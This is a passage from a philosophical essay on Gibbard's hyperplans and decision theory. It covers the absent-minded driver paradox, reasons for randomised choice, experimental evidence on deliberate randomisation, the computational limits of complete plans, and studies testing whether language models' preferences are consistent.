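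Suppose the driver has adopted the best plan and comes to an exit. Over many trips he would reach the first exit every time and the second two times out of three, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He now considers continuing with some other probability *p* for the rest of the trip. From the first exit this is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², and from the second it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*). Weighted by his beliefs, the total is

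0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

Keeping to a probability of 2/3 gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.6, but switching to 1/3 gives 1.8, so he wants to abandon his plan. Yet he knew at the bar that he would come to an exit, and his preferences haven't changed.

If he did switch, he would have to revise his beliefs as well. If he continues with probability 1/3, he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and would rather continue with probability 1/2. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. But judged from the bar, that plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the fair coin is worth.

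Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. On their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he exits now, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now and follows the plan at any later exit, he expects 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. So he has no reason to depart from the plan.

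Piccione and Rubinstein give this calculation and prove that every optimal plan passes the test. But in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event. If he reasons his way to exiting here, he would presumably reason the same way at the other exit. They report Joseph Halpern's answer that if the driver were going to change his plan, he would do so at the first exit, so he should evaluate any change as if he were there, where the original plan is best. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who draws conclusions from wanting to change his plan should also draw conclusions from *not* wanting to.

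*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) separates the two assumptions, one about what a change of mind affects and one about what the driver believes. It defines two tests for a plan, each combining a decision theory with a rule for beliefs. Causal decision theory counts only what the present act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates about the agent's behaviour elsewhere. The results for the driver are below, next to Piccione and Rubinstein's first calculation.

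| What a change of mind affects | What the driver believes | Chance of exiting | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rest of the trip | he is at each exit as often as he would be over many trips | 5/9 | 1.19 |
| this exit only (causal) | the same | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| both exits, including one he may have passed (evidential) | each ending is as likely as it was at the bar | 1/3 | 1.33 |

The evidential test agrees with the original plan because every trip reaches an exit, so the driver learns nothing about how the trip will end from reaching one. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that the evidential test and the optimal plan always agree when a player has only one information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) says that how to treat the driver's separate "selves" is controversial, but finds that optimal plans pass both tests.

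A plan can pass without being optimal, though. Suppose a forgetful person has to turn twice and gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 for going one way and then the other. If she expects to go left at one turn, she should go left at the other. Going left both times therefore passes, although going right both times is twice as good.

Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, would rule out the problem as stated, because he thinks an information set should never contain two points on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called on first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this change allows an average payoff the driver can't achieve. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, the agents get 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.

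The driver has good reason to keep to his plan, since the argument for revising it leads to a plan he can see is worse. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that commitment is the right rule of behaviour, though they don't think anyone has resolved the paradox. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) relies on the consistency between planning and acting in a model of someone who responds to repeated offers without knowing how many came before. This consistency makes it possible to find the equilibria without specifying her beliefs about the date.

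But the calculation that supports keeping to the plan also shows that the driver can't derive the plan's probability from the values at an exit. Exiting and continuing are each worth 1.6, so every lottery between them is too. A hyperplan that permitted every option with the highest value there would therefore permit him to continue with certainty, and if he did so at both exits he would end up at the motel. He has to compare whole plans from the bar to arrive at 2/3.

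### Four other reasons to randomise

The absent-minded driver randomises because he can't plan to act differently at two places he can't tell apart. Most stochastic policies exist for other reasons, and the reason determines what we can infer about the acts from their probabilities.

A coin toss may simply break a tie. Ida can choose between the bus and the train with any probabilities she likes, since both are acceptable.

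Someone who is still learning may randomise to explore. A common method is to take the option that seems best most of the time and a random one otherwise. If the traveller picks at random on one trip in ten, she walks on at least one trip in thirty, even if she thinks walking is worse. This is reasonable because she gains information, but she could often get it without randomising. Suppose walking is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 4 otherwise, and each ride is worth 10. Trying the walk once loses her 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average. With ten trips to make, the chance of finding a better route is worth 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8, so she should walk on the first trip. With five trips, it is worth only 4, so she shouldn't walk at all. She can therefore decide whether to walk from what she knows and how many trips remain, and choosing at random is an easy substitute for that calculation.

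A player who wants to be unpredictable, like Pat, needs to choose with particular probabilities, and her opponent must not know the result of each draw before he moves.

Finally, a designer may reward randomness itself by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the bonus in each state is the temperature times the entropy, the best policy is a softmax policy, and its small chance of walking is no longer a mistake. The bonus also changes the values of earlier actions. At a temperature of 1, the value of a state becomes the natural logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all its actions. Counting the option of waiting, A is then worth ln(e¹⁰ + e¹⁰ + e⁶) ≈ 10.70, while B is worth ln(e¹⁰ + e⁸) ≈ 10.13. A gains more mainly because two of its actions tie for best. The bus and the train therefore no longer tie, and the best policy takes the bus 64 per cent of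 the time, the train 36 per cent and the walk 0.08 per cent. With lotteries as options, the hyperplan for this objective permits only that mixture at Home. If Ida's choices showed the same frequencies only because her coin was biased, an observer might wrongly conclude that she slightly preferred the bus.

### People who change their answers

People also choose differently when they face the same question again. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, by the economists Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), tested whether people do this on purpose. Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between lotteries in ten pairs. Each lottery's payout depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In three pairs, one lottery was better by any sensible standard, and in three more, one was clearly better. The other four pairs were "hard", with no obvious winner. In one hard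 pair, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar.

In one part of the experiment, the students saw each question several times with other questions in between, and nobody told them about the repetition. In a later part, they knowingly answered seven of the questions three times in a row. The researchers paid them for only one randomly drawn round from these two parts, so nobody could diversify by collecting on several answers. But if the draw fell on one of the three rounds of a repeated question, a student who had chosen one lottery twice and the other once received a two-to-one mixture of them.

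Ninety per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent still did when the repetitions were in a row, almost always on hard questions. Agranov and Ortoleva also offered to let a simulated coin decide for one token, and 29 per cent of the students accepted at least once.

Indifference is a poor explanation of these results. If the students changed their answers because the lotteries were equally good, they should have done so mainly when the expected values or utilities were very close, but closeness predicted little. In the pair above, the averages differ by 7.25 tokens, and 48 per cent of the students changed their answers when the question was repeated in a row. In another hard pair, the averages are equal, and only 38 per cent did. An indifferent student would also have no reason to pay for a coin, since choosing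 either lottery is free. The coin is weaker evidence than the changed answers, however, because 4 per cent of the students paid for it even when one lottery was better by any sensible standard.

Incomparability fits the pattern better. It allows people to vary their answers over a wide range of lotteries, just as an extra £100 didn't settle Nell's choice of career. A fee of one token might not deter them either. But incomparability only makes it okay to change one's answer and doesn't explain why so many people would want to. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 79 per cent of those who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so deliberately, and they typically mentioned hedging or diversification.

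Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the students wanted to randomise. They count 61 per cent as fitting only this explanation, because those students varied their answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were in a row. Another 23 per cent varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which could be due to mistakes or changing tastes. The conclusion assumes that tastes don't change between a question and its immediate repetition. If they do, the students may simply have chosen what they preferred at each moment.

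Later studies support the basic finding. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated it and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. People randomised more when conspicuous features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favoured different options. *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* (Adamo and Coricelli) also replicated the finding while tracking people's mouse movements. In *Ranges of Randomization*, most people wanted to randomise over wide ranges of values. Indifference is unlikely to explain this, since a small change in value should break a tie.

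A taste for randomising may come from difficulty in comparing options. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey, relates the evidence to incomplete preferences as well as to departures from expected utility. In one model that Agranov and Ortoleva used in the original study, an agent has several utility functions and values each lottery at the lowest cash equivalent that any of them gives it. This kind of rule can favour a coin toss, as it does for the earlier agent who was uncertain between two value functions. One function valued the bus at 10 and the train at 8, and the other valued the bus at 8 and the train at 10. If she judges every option by its lower value, each ride is worth 8, but an even lottery between them is worth 9 because both functions value it at 9. She therefore prefers the coin toss to either ride, although her reason for tossing the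 coin is that her two value functions conflict.

If the students did want a mixture, their answers don't show that they thought each lottery okay every time. A student who wants to choose each lottery at least once in three rounds thinks it would be a mistake to choose the same one throughout. Her hyperplan permits either lottery in the first two rounds, but if she has chosen the same one twice, it requires the other in the third.

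## Whether a finite agent could be hyperdecided

The traveller's journey has only three places and eight options, so she can settle every choice in a minute or two. A full hyperplan covers every circumstance anyone could be in, and a hyperdecided person would also have an answer to every question of fact. Whether a finite agent could be hyperdecided depends on what it takes to have a complete plan. An agent might store a plan but be unable to work out what the plan permits, or it might return a verdict on every case without having settled any of them.

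### Storing the plan

Suppose a model describes each circumstance by 300 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining. These features have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no agent could store a table with an entry for each combination.

Answering the 300 questions takes only 300 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A plan takes far more because it has to cover every way the world could be. If every circumstance has two options, each entry in a table of verdicts is one of three non-empty sets of options, and the whole table takes about 3 × 10⁹⁰ bits.

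An agent doesn't need a table if she has a rule. "Permit every option that doesn't involve lying, and if every option does, permit them all" covers every circumstance in one sentence. But only a few plans have short rules, because descriptions of *B* bits can specify at most 2^*B* plans. With ten features instead of 300, there are 1,024 circumstances and 3¹⁰²⁴ hyperplans, which is about 2¹⁶²³. Descriptions of 1,523 bits are only 100 bits shorter than the table, yet they can specify at most one plan in every 2¹⁰⁰. So nearly all hyperplans are patternless lists. If there are infinitely many circumstances, most hyperplans have no finite description.

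This excludes fewer plans that people would want than one might expect from the numbers, because the plans people care about mostly follow a pattern. Nobody wants, for example, a plan about lying whose verdicts vary at random from one street to the next.

Gibbard's demand that a plan permit the same options on subjectively equivalent occasions also reduces the number of entries. A machine with 40 bits of memory, counting everything in it that can vary, has at most 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. It can distinguish at most that many circumstances, so a plan for its own choices never needs more entries. A table with that many entries would still take about 1.7 trillion bits, far more than the machine's 40. A hyperplan also covers the choices of agents with larger memories, and there is no largest possible agent.

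### Working out the verdicts

A short rule doesn't help an agent who can't apply it. For example, the rule "Permit every move that preserves the best result you can force" covers every position in chess, but nobody has worked out which first moves it permits.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning takes only polynomial time if the agent can see which state she is in and the model lists all the states. The work then grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They also proved that planning is PSPACE-complete if the agent can only partly observe the state, even if the process ends after a fixed number of steps. This makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that these problems take exponential time in the worst case.

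Much of the difficulty comes from the number of histories. If an agent makes one of two observations before each of twenty choices, a complete plan has to cover 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 histories. The rescuers in the flooded mine avoided most of this growth because the order of their readings didn't matter, but in general every history may lead to a different belief state.

An agent who decides as she goes makes only twenty choices, but one choice can be as hard as the whole plan. Suppose she can take a sure reward of 50 or enter a partially observable process. Entering is okay only if some policy for the process earns at least 50. To decide whether entering is okay, she has to answer the question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved hard.

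Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that if the process can go on forever, no algorithm can always tell whether some policy earns more than a given amount, even with discounting. But discounting does allow good approximations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the agent can find the best total to within 0.01 by looking only 66 steps ahead. She still may not know whether the best total equals the sure reward or is slightly below it, which determines whether entering is okay.

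### Good acts and exact ties

The same trouble arises in much simpler choices. Suppose the bus is worth 10 and the value of the train depends on a computer program. If the program stops after *n* steps, the train is worth 10 − 2⁻ⁿ. If the program runs forever, the train is worth 10. The traveller can work out the train's value as accurately as she likes. For example, if she runs the program for 20 steps and it hasn't stopped, the train is worth 10 to within a millionth.

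A plan to permit exactly the best options permits both rides if the program runs forever, and only the bus if it stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no algorithm can return the set of okay acts for every choice of this kind. Yet the traveller can comply with the hyperplan in all of these choices, without being able to compute it, by always taking the bus.

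With a small change, no algorithm can even pick a best act every time. Suppose the program prints "bus" or "train" when it stops, and the ride it names loses 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the step at which it stops. For any algorithm that chooses rides, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on this very choice and prints its pick, so that the algorithm picks the worse ride. But the traveller can still come close. She runs the program for ten steps, takes the better ride if it has stopped, and takes either one if it hasn't. She never loses more than 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

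Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found a similar gap in 2015 for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. They proved that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's exactly optimal policy. For any fixed distance from the optimum, some program's guesses do settle on a policy within that distance, though nobody could tell when the guesses had stopped changing.

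Permitting everything within a margin of the best doesn't help by itself, because no algorithm can always tell whether an option lies exactly on the margin. The planner's rule has to allow for errors in her estimates. She can estimate each value to within 0.01 and permit every option whose estimate is within 0.02 of the highest estimate. This permits all the best options and no option more than 0.04 worse than the best. She can apply the rule wherever she can estimate the values, so it defines a hyperplan she can compute. For an option slightly worse than the best, however, whether the rule permits it depends on the particular estimates, and another method of estimating might reverse the result.

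### An output for every case

A neural network also gives a verdict on every case, and it is easy to build. Suppose a network has 300 yes-or-no inputs and outputs a score for each of two options. It permits any option with a positive score. If neither score is positive, it permits the option with the higher score, or both if the scores are equal. The network is a hyperplan for all 2³⁰⁰ circumstances in the model, and it fits in a small file. Mathematicians call such a function total, because it has an output for every input.

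But an untrained network with random weights is also a total function. It returns a verdict on every circumstance, and nobody would say that it had settled 2³⁰⁰ questions about what to do. Una, who can't decide between the bus and the train, will also name one if pressed. To count as settled, a verdict should at least stay the same when the question is reworded, and the agent should be prepared to act on it.

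People have the opposite difficulty, because they stand by their rules but the rules may not define a total function. Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, a review of Gibbard's later book on meaning, points out that speakers don't anticipate every situation to which their words might apply. He imagines giving a clever fourteen-year-old a quick explanation of omega, the first infinite ordinal, which comes after all the whole numbers. She says no when asked whether omega plus 7 is different from omega plus 12, because she thinks of omega as infinity. Her answer is wrong on the standard understanding of omega, but Morton doubts there is a fact about whether she had that understanding.

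Someone who plans never to lie may be in the same position when a friend asks about Saturday, the day of his surprise party. Her one-sentence rule seemed to cover every circumstance, but if she has never considered whether a misleading silence is a lie, it may not determine what she should do.

### How language models choose

Language models answer almost any question, so researchers can test whether their answers amount to settled verdicts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each one. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs,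 so an algorithm selected the most informative ones to ask about.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the better outcome wins about 76 per cent of the time.

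Larger models chose more decisively and were more consistent across framings, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of completeness. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences like the coffee drinker's. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so these models' choices have a real order.

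However, decisiveness is a poor measure of whether someone has made up her mind. Under the standard definition, which Mazeika and colleagues also give, someone who is exactly indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences about them. But she would choose each about half the time, so their measure would count her preferences as less complete. Here is how four respondents would score if the two outcomes were taking the bus and taking the train.

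| Respondent | "Bus or train?" | "Train or bus?" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth, who thinks the bus is required | bus | bus | 100% bus |
| Ida, who thinks both are okay | tosses a coin | tosses a coin | about 50% |
| Una, who is undecided | tosses a coin | tosses a coin | about 50% |
| A model that always picks the first option listed | bus | train | 50% |

Combining the two orders removes the bias of the last respondent from the average, but makes it look just like Ida and Una.

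A good fit to the Thurstonian model doesn't rule out incomparable options either. Suppose Nell chooses the clarinet course over the same course with a £100 fee 99 per cent of the time, and chooses law about half the time against either. The model can fit these choices by giving law a very large variance. It can fail once we add the law course with a £100 fee, which she rejects 99 per cent of the time in favour of law without one. There are now two comparisons between one course without a fee and the other course with one, and the model implies that she picks the cheaper course at least 95 per cent of the time in at least one of them. If she picks it only about half the time in both, the model can't fit her choices. A test for incomparability in a language model would need sets of four outcomes like these.

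Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much models' answers depend on a question's format. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. They also set the temperature to 0 to minimize randomness in the models' answers.

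All five models changed their answers substantially. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often above 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. That is only about a third of the distance between adjacent answers, but it means that reversing a list often shifted answers by more than the typical gap between countries. Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when a model is allowed to answer that it is indifferent. A model forced to choose between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria will name a country, even if it would have rated the two outcomes equally good.

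The two studies are compatible up to a point, because a model's average choices may form a stable ranking even if its individual answers depend on the format. But the individual answers matter to someone who wants to extract a hyperplan. One could treat the format as part of the circumstance, since the model can detect it. The outputs then form a well-defined plan, but its verdict on a moral question may change when somebody reverses a list. If the format isn't part of the circumstance, the model has no single verdict on some questions.

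Both studies date from early 2025, and newer models may be more consistent. They also asked about preferences and opinions, not which acts are okay. To distinguish Ida from Una, a researcher would have to offer "both are okay" and "I haven't decided" as separate answers, then check whether the model gave the same answer when the question was reformatted and whether it acted on that answer.

### Commitment without complete opinions

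Gibbard's hyperplanners are imaginary, so he doesn't need any real person to be hyperdecided. But under his principle of commitment, a real person is committed to whatever she would accept in every hyperdecided state she could reach without changing her mind. Morton explains in his note on the principle that she may add beliefs and plans where she had none, but may not come to believe anything she now denies.

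The principle is meant to explain how a finite person can have opinions on questions she has never considered. For example, someone may add two even hundred-digit numbers and get an odd number. She is inclined to give that answer, but her understanding of addition commits her to a different one.

Gibbard's argument that being okay supervenes on plain facts works in the same way, as the traveller's journey shows. For each of the 147 hyperplans, one can list the permitted acts in plain factual terms. If a hyperplan permits both rides at Home, left and right at A, and left at B, then the okay acts are exactly those on the list "a ride from Home, a turn at A or the left turn at B". The list differs between hyperplans, but every hyperplan has one, so even a traveller who hasn't decided anything is committed to the claim that some factual description fits all the okay acts and no others.

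#### Morton's objection

Morton has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he knows that he has none. A hyperdecided state has to include an opinion on this. Suppose he adds the belief that the next prime minister will be a woman. Because he may only add beliefs, he keeps the belief that he has no opinion. He now believes that the next prime minister will be a woman and also that he doesn't believe it. Adding the opposite belief leads to the same absurdity, so however he completes his beliefs, he will still believe that they are incomplete.

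If a hyperdecided state had to be one that a functioning agent could be in, an agent in that state would notice that she had an opinion on everything. The principle would then imply that all of us are committed to thinking our opinions complete, which is false. Strictly speaking, nobody who knows she is undecided could reach such a state just by adding beliefs, since she would also have to give up the belief that she is undecided. If there are no states for her to reach, it is trivially true that she would accept any claim in all of them, so the principle would commit her to everything.

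A more careful completion could mark which beliefs are new, so that Morton would think that he used to have no opinion about the prime minister but now has one. This removes the absurdity, but Morton thinks it leaves too many possible completions for Gibbard's purposes. A person could have a verdict on every act and still believe, falsely, that there is some act on which she has none. Similarly, some consistent systems of arithmetic contain the statement "*n* has property P" for each number *n* and also "some number lacks P". In the same way, a hyperdecided person could have a factual description that fits each act she thinks okay, and yet believe that some okay act doesn't fit it. She would then deny the claim that Gibbard thinks everyone is committed to.

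This part of the objection doesn't apply to the traveller's journey. If she has a verdict on each of the eight options and believes that there are only eight, she can deduce the general claim by ordinary logic. With infinitely many acts, no finite proof can derive a conclusion about all of them from the separate verdicts.

#### Hyperplans as a test of consistency

A defender of Gibbard can reply that a hyperdecided state is only a device for checking whether opinions are consistent. Logicians use complete sets of sentences in this way. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a sentence follows from others if and only if it belongs to every complete and consistent set that contains them. This test works even if no person could believe all the sentences in such a set.

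For example, suppose someone thinks that the bus is okay, that the bus and the train aren't both okay, and that the train is okay if the bus is. None of the seven non-empty sets of options at Home fits all three opinions, so the opinions are inconsistent. She can find this out without imagining a person who has decided everything.

The reply also applies to the prime minister example. A possible world in which the next prime minister is a woman and Morton has no opinion on the matter is not absurd, and may be the actual world. It becomes absurd only if one treats the world as a list of his beliefs. An infinite number of acts is also not a problem if a hyperplan is a function, because "Some okay act doesn't fit the description" is true of a function only if the function permits an act that doesn't fit.

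This defence suits Yalcin, who builds hyperplans out of sets and possible worlds, better than it suits Gibbard, who explains inconsistency by disagreement between states of mind. If nobody could be in a hyperdecided state, it is harder to see how disagreement between such states explains anything. A reader who accepts only the function can keep the test for consistency but needs a different explanation of consistency. Morton also complains that Gibbard names his hyperdecided characters after Greek gods, which encourages readers to think of them as real agents.

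#### Plans that depend on our limits

Morton also objects that people make many of their plans because of their limits, and would make different plans without those limits. His 2014 review gives the example of a man who knows that if he goes to apologise, he will lose his temper and shout abuse. He would be a fool to go, although a man with perfect self-control should go. Similarly, scientists don't plan experiments whose results they could understand only with statistics they can't master.

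A hyperplan can allow for this, because the circumstances it covers include what the agent is like. It can require the bad-tempered man to stay at home and a calmer man to apologize. The plan covers an unlimited range of cases, but the people in those cases can be as limited as they really are. The objection does succeed against anyone who recommends that the rest of us do what a hyperdecided person would do.

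Plans about one's own planning are harder for Gibbard. Suppose a woman with two job offers plans not to make up her mind until Friday. If she became hyperdecided on Monday just by adding opinions, she would have a verdict on the jobs while still planning not to form one yet. A hyperplan treated as a function avoids this conflict, because it can require waiting on Monday and permit either job on Friday without her having to adopt any of this on Monday.

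The entries for other people raise a further difficulty. To decide what Caesar should do at the Rubicon from his own point of view, we would need to know his attitudes to honour and his family name, and what he knew about hundreds of people whose names are now lost. Morton thinks this leaves Gibbard with a dilemma. If we plan for Caesar with the little we know, our plan may turn out terribly for reasons he could have foreseen. If we instead say what a perfect plan for him would require, we are no longer planning but making a claim about a plan. Someone with a general rule against starting civil wars can avoid putting herself in Caesar's place, but she has to defend the rule even where it would lead to disaster.

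A hyperdecided person would also have beliefs about everything she was going to do. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that, with certain provisos, nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something she has already predicted she will do. He concludes that a fully rational and omniscient agent is impossible, and that theories that explain reasons by what such an agent would choose must fail. A hyperdecided person doesn't have to be omniscient, since some of her beliefs may be false. But if Baker is right, she could only carry out her plans, not reconsider them.

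### Partial plans and small worlds

Real plans usually leave most questions open. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes someone who settles on a strategy for certain questions before an evening interview. She works out some of the details in advance and leaves the rest until she is in the room. Her partial plan shows what she still needs to decide and rules out answers that don't fit the strategy. Bratman thinks that plans like this let people organise their lives over time within the limits of what they can know and work out.

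The traveller can plan in the same way. If she decides only to take the bus, 6 of her 18 policies remain. When she gets to A, she chooses among three options, and she may never have to think about B. The agent with twenty choices to make would face twenty questions instead of two million. She gives up the assurance of a complete plan, because an early choice may turn out badly if she hasn't thought about what follows it.

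A partial plan can also hold an agent to one course when their hyperplan permits several. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He can't compare the values on each side, so he may decide to stay and then, with no new reason, decide to leave. Each decision is permissible when he makes it, as Nell's two swaps were. Bratman argues that switching like this makes him less self-governing over time, even if he acts on his own values at every moment. A prior decision can keep him from switching, and because it is only a partial plan, he can still revise the details, as a law student may move from criminal law to tort law without giving up her degree.

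Leonard Savage faced the same problem in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its extreme would mean choosing a single policy for one's whole life, which Savage thought ridiculous because it is far beyond human powers. He thought people couldn't plan even a picnic this way. They have to work with small worlds, which leave out most distinctions between possible states and treat something as a final outcome when it really opens up further choices.

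The journey is a small world of this kind. The reward of 10 for going left at A stands for everything that happens to the traveller afterwards. She can easily have a complete plan within the model, but a distinction the model omits may change which choices are okay. Suppose going left at A is really worth 14 in sunshine and 6 in rain, going right is worth 6 in sunshine and 14 in rain, and each kind of weather is equally likely. Both turns are worth 10 on average, so the small world seems accurate. But if she can see the weather when she gets to A, she can always choose the turn worth 14. The bus is then worth 14 and the train still 10, so her complete plan for the small world should not have permitted the train. Savage gave no general rule for choosing a small world that avoids such mistakes, and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.
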